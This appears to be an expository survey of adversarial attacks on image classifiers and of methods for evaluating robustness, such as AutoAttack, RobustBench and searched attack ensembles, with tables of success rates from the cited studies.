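A black-box attacker can use transfer attacks, which work through a substitute model (a surrogate), or query-based attacks. Query-based attacks send inputs to the target and use its outputs to choose the next change. The Square attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes to an image. Hybrid attacks start from surrogates and use the target's outputs to adjust the search.

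Papers on transfer attacks often compare a new method with a few weak ones. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them category by category under common settings. For untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. Unless an attack required something else, they made the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and tested them on seven other ordinary models and five defences.

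The table gives success rates for five attacks that differ mainly in how they compute the gradient. VGG-16 is an older image network, Swin is a transformer, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 8.7% |
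| PI-FGSM | 98.8% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 38.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 53.5% | 22.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 44.3% |

BIM succeeds twice as often as the one-step fast gradient sign method on the surrogate, where the attacker has white-box access, but less often on all 12 other models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that BIM's many steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. Its success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of its strength as a transfer attack.

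The ranking of attacks also depends on the target. PI-FGSM, which passes on any excess change from one pixel to its neighbours, beats VMI-FGSM on DiffPure. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, does far better than PI-FGSM on Swin. MEF, which looks for regions where the loss is flat, beats both on all three targets in the table, which is some evidence that a good transfer attack can stay good when the target changes.

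Many published claims of progress did not hold when the attacks were tested under common settings. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the review's chronological list, ten had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues found similar cases among attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient, and conclude that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

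Giving attacks the same settings isn't always fair either. Ten iterations of BIM need ten gradients, while VMI-FGSM and MEF compute several gradients per iteration, so part of their lead may come from extra computation. The settings can also suit one attack better than another. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services, set the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence margin to zero because the other attacks had no such setting. The paper notes that a real attacker might prefer a large margin, and that its conclusions apply only to the settings it used.

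### Transfer attacks against robust models

Most transfer attacks look much weaker when the target has had adversarial training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget Wang and colleagues used. LGV, a transfer attack that uses many variants of one surrogate, succeeded on about 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 3% against a robust one. Square did less well than LGV on the ordinary network but had the highest success rate of the black-box attacks on the robust one, at 16%. White-box AutoAttack succeeded on 44% of images against the robust network, so a tester with only the black-box results would have thought it much safer than it was.

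Even an old transfer attack, MI-FGSM (BIM with momentum), seems far stronger in the review by Wang and colleagues than in *RobustBlack*. It scored 40.6% against an adversarially trained model in the review, but 1.7% against the robust ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*. The review's larger budget accounts for some of the difference, and the definition of success probably accounts for more. The review counts every misclassified image, including those the model would have got wrong without an attack, whereas *RobustBlack* counts only images whose predicted class changes. In the review, even very weak attacks score about 40% against the same model, which suggests that it would have made most of those errors anyway.

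The attacker's choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. The table shows results for GHOST, a transfer attack that varies its surrogate's internal connections, and BASES, a hybrid attack that adjusts each surrogate's weight based on the target's outputs.

| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
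| GHOST | robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES | ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| BASES | robust Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Robust surrogates work better against robust targets and worse against ordinary ones. According to Djilani and colleagues, an earlier benchmark of 59 black-box attacks also found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target are trained similarly.

Benchmarks that use only ordinary surrogates therefore underestimate the attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled attack and defence as a game to estimate the size of this effect. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 (an increase of 12.6 percentage points) and by 2.15 on ImageNet (4.2 points). These figures imply that the loss on CIFAR-10 rose from about 5 points to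 about 17.

Access can also change the ranking of defences. One model that Djilani and colleagues tested combines a robust network with an ordinary one and ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. Against seven of the black-box attacks, it did worse than models with plain adversarial training, which ranked 17th or lower. The researchers suspect that its ordinary half resembles the attackers' surrogates. This model was an exception, because across the nine defences, those that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted black-box attacks better too, until the differences levelled off among the strongest few. For adversarially trained image classifiers, a white-box ranking of defences is therefore a reasonable first guess at the black-box ranking. The results for BIM and LGV suggest that the same guess is less reliable for attacks.

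### Changes that norms describe badly

Some changes are hard to describe with any ℓp norm. If an attacker shifts a black-and-white drawing one pixel to the right, many pixels along its edges flip between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible, though a person sees the same drawing. Testing a defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't cover this attack, and raising the budget to 1 wouldn't be a sensible test because the attacker could then replace the whole image.

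A sticker on a road sign might cover 25 pixels, so its ℓ0 size is 25. But an ℓ0 budget of 25 also allows changes to 25 scattered pixels, which no sticker of that size could cover. A model could therefore be weak against scattered changes and fairly safe from stickers.

DiffAttack, one of the methods in the review by Wang and colleagues, alters the internal representation from which a diffusion model generates the image, instead of searching among pixels. The result looks natural, but Wang and colleagues found that the trade-off was lower success on other models.

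Scionis and colleagues say that their framework could include patches and semantic changes, since it needs only one distance per image. Researchers would still have to define that distance, perhaps as degrees of rotation or the area of a patch, and each definition would need its own curve because degrees and ℓ2 lengths can't share an axis. But an attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best, which is how accuracy fell below random guessing in the benchmark that *Auto-ART* describes.

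## Which components help, and under what conditions

Some attack components might be best everywhere, even if no complete attack is. To look for such components, Sheatsley and colleagues compared attacks that differ in a single component, testing 1,690 hypotheses of the form "component 1 is better than component 2 when a condition holds".

### One hypothesis from start to finish

The condition can be one of the seven datasets, one of 63 threat models (three norms, each with 21 weights on computing time), or the choice of another component. There are 20 pairs to compare: six from the four losses, six from the four optimisers, three each from the saliency maps and norm layers, and one each from random restart and change of variables. Combining these pairs with every possible condition gives the 1,690 hypotheses.

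The identity loss is better than the DLR loss on NSL-KDD. Of the 576 attacks, 144 use the identity loss, and each has a partner that differs only in using DLR. Comparing each pair under all 63 threat models gives 9,072 comparisons, each won by the attack with the smaller area between its curve and the PEA. The identity loss won 93% of them, and this share is the effect size.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It also takes account of how large the differences are, as in this made-up example with five pairs:

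| Pair | Area with identity loss | Area with DLR | Better loss | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | identity | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | DLR | 2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | identity | 3 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | identity | 4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | identity | 5 |

The ranks add up to 13 for the identity loss and 2 for DLR. If neither loss were better, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one. Six of the 32 possible patterns split the ranks at least this unevenly, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. An effect size of 80% from five pairs is therefore weak evidence. For the real hypothesis, the p-value was below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number the software could represent.

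With a threshold of 0.01, 1,690 tests could produce about 17 false positives, so the researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.000006 (0.01 divided by 1,690). On the non-robust models, 1,536 hypotheses met this threshold.

### Results on non-robust models

| Component | Tests | Significant | Winners of the significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 504 | 503 | Adam 50%, SGD 33%, Momentum Best Start 16% |
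| Loss | 504 | 472 | identity 224, cross-entropy 161, Carlini-Wagner 87, DLR 0 |
| Norm layer | 255 | 205 | ℓ∞ 163, ℓ0 34, ℓ2 8 |
| Saliency map | 255 | 187 | none 131, either map 56 |
| Random restart | 86 | 83 | on 51, off 32 |
| Change of variables | 86 | 86 | off 86 |

Adam was included in only half of the optimiser tests, so a 50% share means it won nearly all the tests that included it. The other shares are what we would expect if SGD nearly always beat the remaining two optimisers and Momentum Best Start nearly always beat Backward SGD. The average order of the optimisers therefore hardly changed between conditions, although the rankings of whole attacks did.

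Change of variables performed worse in every test. On MNIST under ℓ∞, the attacks that used it were visibly weaker as a group. However, all 576 attacks have a norm layer, which can interfere with change of variables, so the result may not apply to attacks without a norm layer.

Random restart helped under most conditions but not all. It is poorly suited to ℓ0, which 21 of the 63 threat models use. If it lost under all 21, they would account for most of its 32 defeats. The researchers' later code library, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has an ℓ0 version of random restart that randomly changes only as many features as the budget allows.

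Sheatsley and colleagues report that the ℓ∞ layer beat the ℓ2 layer in 21 of 42 tests, even though the budget was measured in ℓ2. They suggest that scaling each change by the size of its gradient may be unnecessary. There are only 21 ℓ2 threat models, so the 42 tests probably include comparisons with the ℓ0 layer, and the ℓ∞ layer may have won every direct comparison with the ℓ2 layer. Computing time could be part of the reason, since 20 of the 21 threat models count it and the longer ℓ∞ steps may reach the decision boundary sooner.

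### Components that depend on each other

A component that helps on average can still be the wrong choice for a particular attack. The main MNIST ranking in the 2023 study lists only a few attacks, but an appendix gives the budgets of all 576, including the hybrids between APGD-DLR and the new ℓ∞ attack that beat it. The table shows the ℓ∞ budget each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1%, without random restart or change of variables.

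| Loss | Saliency map | SGD | Momentum Best Start | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy | DeepFool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DLR | none | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| DLR | DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With all three optimisers, DeepFool's map makes cross-entropy attacks stronger and DLR attacks much weaker. APGD-DLR needs a budget of 0.24. Adding the map alone raises this to 0.56, and switching to cross-entropy alone raises it to 0.29, so a tester who changed one component at a time would reject both changes. Making both together lowers the budget to 0.23, and dropping random restart as well gives the winning attack, at 0.22.

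Adam needs a larger budget than SGD in every row, although it won nearly all of its tests. Those tests measure area over the whole range of budgets and combine all three norms on each dataset. Adam did better under ℓ0, where it matched or beat SGD with all four losses when the attack had no saliency map, random restart or change of variables. A tester who chose Adam for an ℓ∞ attack because of its overall results could get a weaker attack.

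DLR did not come out ahead in any of its tests, yet the best ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST use it. Two-thirds of the DLR attacks in the pool have a saliency map, and the table suggests that at least DeepFool's map works badly with DLR. The study's version of DLR may also have no gradient on datasets with two classes. The tests are therefore weak evidence against using APGD-DLR, which has no saliency map, on datasets with more than two classes.

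Sheatsley and colleagues also give conflicting advice about saliency maps for ℓ0 attacks on MNIST. They say that DeepFool's map was almost always better than the Jacobian map, but elsewhere they expect the Jacobian map to do better. The published budgets favour DeepFool's map, which needed a smaller budget than the Jacobian map with each of the four losses when attacks used SGD and no preparation of the input.

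A component can also perform poorly in a comparison because its settings are unsuitable. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the Fast Minimum-Norm attack so that a tester can swap its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, and tunes the settings separately for each combination. The method tries some random settings and records the median size of the successful changes to the input. It then fits a statistical model to these results to choose which settings to try next. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller changes than the attacks it was compared with. The best settings can differ between models, so the tuning has to be repeated for each new model.

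### What the p-values show

The p-values in the 2023 study are tiny largely because it makes so many comparisons. The 9,072 comparisons in the NSL-KDD example are far from independent, since the same 144 pairs of attacks appear under every threat model and changing the weight on time from 0.4 to 0.5 barely alters an attack's score. If they were all independent, a loss would need to win about 52.4% of them for a test that counts wins to give a significant result. With only 144 independent comparisons, it would need to win about 69%, and the smallest possible p-value would be about $10^{-43}$.

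The tests also overlap. In 1,260 of the 1,690 hypotheses, the condition is a threat model, and many of these threat models differ only slightly in the weight on time. Winning 60 such tests is therefore much weaker evidence for a component than winning 60 separate experiments. Dividing the threshold by 1,690 allows for the number of tests, but it doesn't correct for related comparisons within each test.

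Effect sizes are more informative. Half of the hypotheses had an effect size above 80%, a substantial advantage, but others passed the threshold with much smaller effects. Without change of variables, for example, cross-entropy beat the Carlini-Wagner loss in only 61% of comparisons, so a tester who always chose cross-entropy would often choose the weaker attack. The hypotheses at the bottom of the list had effect sizes of 49% and 50% and p-values near 1, so they showed no difference.

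### What changes on robust models

Sheatsley and colleagues repeated the tests on the robust models. Only 334 of the 1,690 effect sizes changed by 10 percentage points or more, but some changed a great deal. The earlier values in this table are calculated from the new effect sizes and the changes reported in the study.

| Hypothesis | Dataset | Non-robust model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy is better than DLR | CIFAR-10 | 51% | 96% |
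| No saliency map is better than DeepFool's | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy is better than the identity loss | MalMem | 26% | 69% |
| No random restart is better than random restart | MalMem | 55% | 90% |
| The identity loss is better than DLR | NSL-KDD | 93% | 57% |

Adam also lost its advantage over SGD on MalMem, where its effect size fell by 39 points to 46%, meaning it won fewer than half of the comparisons. The result is still listed as "Adam is better than SGD", with a p-value below 0.00001. A small p-value can indicate a difference in either direction, and a component can win less often but by larger margins.

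None of the 15 largest changes has MNIST as its condition, although the top ℓ2 attacks on MNIST fell far down the ranking when the model was robust. Each hypothesis has only one condition, so none covers MNIST and ℓ2 together, and the tests can miss a change confined to one norm on one dataset.

The researchers suggest that cross-entropy does well on robust models because it matches the loss used in adversarial training, but this match doesn't seem to be enough. On the robust NSL-KDD model, where the losses also matched, cross-entropy beat DLR in just 55% of comparisons, and the p-value of 0.000064 missed the study's threshold. The non-robust models were also trained with cross-entropy, so the only new element in adversarial training was PGD's use of that loss. One could equally expect this training to make a model especially resistant to cross-entropy attacks.

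Cross-entropy can also lead away from an adversarial example, because it depends on the scores of all the classes. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) contrasts it with the margin loss, which uses only the correct class and the leading wrong one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with three classes whose logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and has logits (1, 0, 0). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, two possible changes are:

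| Change | New logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | class 1, correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | class 3, wrong |

Maximising cross-entropy leads to the change (0, 0.8), which fails. An attack that maximises the lead of one wrong class over the correct class finds the change that works. With two classes, these two objectives can't conflict, because cross-entropy then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

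Similar failures can occur on real models. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could not bring one model's accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning and with an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attack change any pixel to any value, so the attack itself must have been at fault. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

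### Removing parts of AutoAttack

Another way to judge a component is to remove it from a strong attack and see whether the attack gets weaker. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), did this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that have not yet fooled the model. They also switched off AutoAttack's random starts and its averaging of gradients over several queries (Expectation over Transformation).

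The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three were adversarially trained: a WideResNet, a PreActResNet and a transformer called XCiT. The fourth, a ResNet, used the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which obscures gradients. The table shows the success rate after each attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and without random starts or gradient averaging.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-Winners-Take-All | Queries per image on WideResNet |
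|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| plus targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| plus targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| plus Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the three adversarially trained models, removing FAB and Square lost at most two successes per 1,000 images in any configuration, and none under ℓ2, while cutting queries by nearly four-fifths. Removing targeted Auto-PGD as well lowered the success rate by between one and four percentage points. That attack uses a version of the DLR loss, so even on robust CIFAR-10 models, DLR can help to find adversarial examples that cross-entropy misses. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because targeted Auto-PGD also tries several wrong classes and uses many more queries.

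On the model with k-Winners-Take-All, removing Square lowered the success rate by about ten points. Square doesn't use gradients, so it still works when they are misleading. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two versions of Auto-PGD for ordinary robust models and the full sequence when a tester suspects that a defence obscures the model's gradients.

Random starts and gradient averaging changed the final success rates on the adversarially trained models by 0.2 points or less, and did not always raise them. The ablation did not include defences that use randomness, against which gradient averaging may still be essential. Random restart also had little effect on MNIST in the 2023 study, raising the ℓ∞ budgets of the SGD and Momentum Best Start attacks in the table above by at most 0.01.

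How much FAB seems to contribute also depends on when it runs. It ran third, on images that had already survived two strong attacks, so the results show what it adds to Auto-PGD, not how strong it is by itself. FAB looks for small changes, and a success rate at one fixed budget doesn't measure how small a successful change is.

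## Evaluating with ensembles of attacks

A tester who can't predict which attack will be strongest on a new model can run several and keep the best result for each input. Running hundreds of attacks on every defence is impractical, so the tester has to choose a few that succeed where others fail.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It contains four attacks:

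- APGD-CE, run once for 100 iterations;
- targeted Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss, run against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change towards each of the same nine classes;
- Square, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The settings are the same for every dataset, model and norm, so the result doesn't depend on how well the tester tunes them. Croce and Hein chose dissimilar attacks because a defence that stops one may fail against another. The table shows four models' accuracy after each ℓ∞ attack.

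| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted Auto-PGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, same training method | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a replacement for the usual cross-entropy training | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

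Square was the strongest of the four attacks on the MNIST model and the weakest on the CIFAR-10 model with the same training. On the last model, a tester who used only APGD-CE would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four, but even it fell almost 12 points short of the best attack on one model. At their worst, the other three fell short by between 59 and 89 points. The four attacks combined were also slightly stronger than the best single attack on the first three models.

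AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and skips images that an earlier attack has already broken, because one adversarial example is enough to count an image as misclassified. The order of the attacks hardly affects the final accuracy, but running them in sequence saves a lot of computation on weak models. Scionis and colleagues found that, under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per image on a model that failed on every image and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

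In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the result of a test that had restarted PGD 180 times and needed far more computation. Accuracy was also lower than reported for all nine randomised models they tested, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

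A fixed ensemble can still miss a weakness. AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.5% accuracy, while the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. Croce and Hein found that Square alone, with more queries and restarts, lowered the model's accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

AutoAttack's standard form also suits some datasets better than others. Its targeted version of the DLR loss, for a target class $t$, is

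$$L = -\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{\pi_1} - (f_{\pi_3} + f_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $f_{\pi_k}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The denominator needs at least four classes. A tester can't use this loss on a phishing detector with two classes, and would have to replace a part of AutoAttack that matters a great deal on photographs.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Hein and six colleagues then built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. Their paper, *RobustBench* (2020), describes more than 120 evaluations. According to its website, the leaderboard began with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms because researchers had studied them most.

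Developers may build defences that pass a fixed public test without being robust. RobustBench therefore restricts which models can enter, excluding, for example, classifiers with zero gradients. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially on models where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness, and offers to add any better attack that complements the standard test.

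In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described RobustBench's ranking as relying on AutoAttack at a single budget. Defences have improved since the 2020 tests, in which the best CIFAR-10 model kept 59.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Two of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 67.8% at that budget.

### Searching for a chain of attacks

Croce and Hein picked their four attacks by hand. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a program to search for a sequence of attacks, in which each attack starts from the altered input that the previous one produced. An early attack can bring the input close to the decision boundary, and a later one may then find an adversarial example that it would have missed from the original input. If the accumulated change exceeds the budget, the method shrinks it before the next attack.

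For ℓ∞, the program chose from six attacks and an "identity attack" that does nothing, which allows for shorter chains. Each attack could have one of eight budgets and one of eight numbers of steps. A chain of three therefore has

$$(7 \times 8 \times 8)^3 \approx 90 \text{ million}$$

possible forms, far too many to test one by one as Sheatsley and colleagues did with their 576 attacks. Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random chains and gives each a score, which adds a penalty for the number of steps to the model's accuracy under attack. It then mixes and mutates chains over many rounds to find ones with lower scores.

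On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the search took three days on one GPU. The chain it found reduced the model's accuracy to 49.2%, compared with 52.1% for the best of 100 random chains. The chain found by the search runs an attack with several target classes twice, then an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Mao and colleagues reused this chain on other defences without searching again. On seven CIFAR-10 models, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points more than AutoAttack did, using 800 gradient computations instead of 4,850. On two ImageNet models, it lowered accuracy by about two points more. A new search on each model lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1 points on both datasets, so a chain found on one model of small photographs worked almost as well on large photographs as a chain found specifically for them.

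The chain did not suit every threat model. When Mao and colleagues searched for chains that would transfer to a black-box target, the program left out some of the strong attacks and selected simpler ones, such as the fast gradient sign method.

The largest gains came when the attacker had no limit on the size of the change. Two defences for telling birds from bicycles kept at least 95% accuracy against each of four separate attacks, which included rotating or shifting the picture and adding fog or other corruptions. A chain of attacks reduced their accuracy to 7.9% and 4.0%. These successes matter only if a person can still recognise the picture, which is less certain after several corruptions.

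### Searching for an attack on a particular defence

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, also let the program change the loss and the model itself. Its search space has three parts:

- eight attacks with their settings, including random starts and gradient averaging;
- losses, which can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits, probabilities or a network's internal features;
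- changes to the model, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with an approximation, as BPDA does.

The program uses the changed model only to create examples, then checks whether they fool the original. It first tries every possible change to the model with APGD-CE and keeps the best. Next it tries 64 configurations of attack and loss on 100 images, using earlier results to choose each new configuration. It tests the best 16 on 200 images, then the best four of those on 400 to find the winner. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas trying all 64 configurations on a test set of 10,000 would take 640,000. The program then repeats the search on the images for which the winner failed, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

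Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. For ten of them, their program found attacks that lowered accuracy by three to 51 points more than AutoAttack did. The table compares some of these results with those of attacks that people designed for the same defence. A detector is a defence that can reject suspicious inputs, and the accuracy figures account for these rejections.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Designed by hand |
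|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, from RobustBench | 59.64% | 59.56% | |
| Adversarial training plus random rotation | 49.5% | 42.0% | |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Detector from 2019 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Detector from 2020 | 77.6% | 26.9% | 31.6% |

The search beat the hand-designed attack once and fell short twice. For k-Winners-Take-All, the researchers had removed the attack known to work, and the search found a different one that was nearly as good. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues claim only that a program can do much of the trial and error, while people still have to invent new kinds of attack.

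Against the 2019 detector, the program selected a relatively weak form of PGD. A stronger attack makes the model very confident in the wrong class, and the detector treats such confidence as a sign of an attack. An evaluator who had dropped weak attacks from the pool because of their poor average results would have missed this one.

On five RobustBench models trained with plain adversarial training, the search improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points, and on one of them AutoAttack did slightly better. Yao and colleagues note that the attacks found for these models were all variations of Auto-PGD. They ran up to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, according to Yao and colleagues, but that excludes the search. On the most robust of the five, the search took 761 minutes and the attack another 226, while AutoAttack took 818.

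Whether a search succeeds can depend on computing time. With a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and the default time limit, the search reduced the k-Winners-Take-All model's accuracy to 63.6%, only slightly below the 64.9% under AutoAttack. Allowing each attack 30 seconds per image lowered accuracy to 17.7%, but the final attack then took 38 hours to run.

### Building an ensemble under a query limit

AutoAttack and both search programs test a model at one budget. Scionis and colleagues wanted ensembles that would estimate the whole accuracy-budget curve with an amount of computation the tester could choose. They built their pool from seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works with every norm. The only new one was a version of Auto-PGD that reduces the allowed change after each success and increases it after each failure. Each attack could also be run with nine wrong classes as targets,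 and most could use five random restarts.

The researchers divided their 30 robust models into 17 for building the ensembles and 13 held out for testing. They ran every attack in the pool for up to 1,000 queries per image and recorded the smallest successful change after every ten queries. These records let them calculate how any combination of the attacks would perform, without rerunning them.

Their greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the most efficient addition. It can add an attack or give more queries to one already in the ensemble. If an addition raises attack $a$ from $q_a$ queries to $\hat q$, and changes the whole allocation from $q$ to $q'$, its value is

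$$g = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(q') - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(q)}{\hat q - q_a}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}$ is the average AOI over the 17 models. The formula gives the improvement per added query.

Suppose attack A reaches an average AOI of 90% with 300 queries and attack B reaches 95% with 1,000. The algorithm chooses A, which gains 30 points per 100 queries, over B, which gains 9.5. It might then be able to either give A another 300 queries, which raises the AOI to 93%, or add 200 queries of attack C, which raises it to 94%. It adds C, because that gains two points per 100 queries instead of one.

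The algorithm stops when it reaches the query limit or when no addition helps. It never removes queries it has already assigned, so it can miss a combination that needs several changes at once. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble contains the one before it, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend the same run later.

The table shows how the largest ensembles divide their 12,000 queries. A dash means the pool had no version of the attack for that norm.

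| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, both losses | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PDGD, a relative of PDPGD | – | – | 6,100 | – |
| ALMA, another minimum-norm attack | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| DDN | – | – | 0 | – |

The best mixture depends on the norm. DDN gets no queries, although it came first under ℓ2 when Cinà and colleagues ranked single attacks. That ranking used different models and a different pool of attacks, so DDN might have ranked lower here anyway. But a strong attack also adds nothing to an ensemble if the other members already find equally small changes on the same images.

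The ensemble with the fewest queries can be enough to reject a weak defence, because more queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, running the other 8,000 on the new defence can't change the order. This ranking applies only to this ensemble.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues computed an AOI for AutoAttack by running it at ten budgets on each model and joining the points with straight lines. The table shows the results on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns compare robust accuracy at the single budget that evaluators usually use for each norm.

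| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, 4,000 queries | Mean AOI, 12,000 queries | AOI matched or beaten, 12,000 queries | Accuracy matched or beaten, 12,000 queries | Mean lead at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

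The evidence for the new ensembles is strongest under ℓ2. Even with 4,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack's accuracy on all 13 models at the usual budget, while AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries. Under ℓ0, there is no AutoAttack result to compare against, but the largest ensemble's AOI was at least 98.1% on every held-out model.

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most published evaluations use, the ensembles offer little improvement. AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points at the usual budget and never needed more than 6,691 queries. The ensembles' small lead in AOI could partly come from linear interpolation between AutoAttack's ten points. A tester who wants one ℓ∞ figure to compare with earlier papers has no strong reason to switch to an ensemble. On robust models, the ensembles take less computation to produce the whole curve, because AutoAttack has to run again at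 every budget.

### How well ensembles carry over

The allocations worked almost as well on new models as on those used to build them. For every norm and query limit, the average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the 17 training models and the 13 held-out models. If the best combination of attacks depended heavily on the individual model, the scores on the held-out models should have dropped much more.

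However, the held-out models aren't very different from the training models. All 30 models are robust classifiers of photographs, and nine of the 13 held-out models come from developers who also supplied a training model. The test shows that an ensemble carries over to another defence similar to those in training. Mao and colleagues' chain is stronger evidence because it carried over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

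AutoAttack is a further example, since Croce and Hein fixed its settings in 2020, before many of these defences existed. Its AOI was above 93% on all 30 models under all three norms, but such a figure can overstate how close it is to the frontier. One ImageNet model, on which AutoAttack's AOI under ℓ2 was 93.7%, kept 20.3% accuracy at the usual budget against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the largest new ensemble. Under ℓ∞, though, AutoAttack's AOI never fell below 98%.

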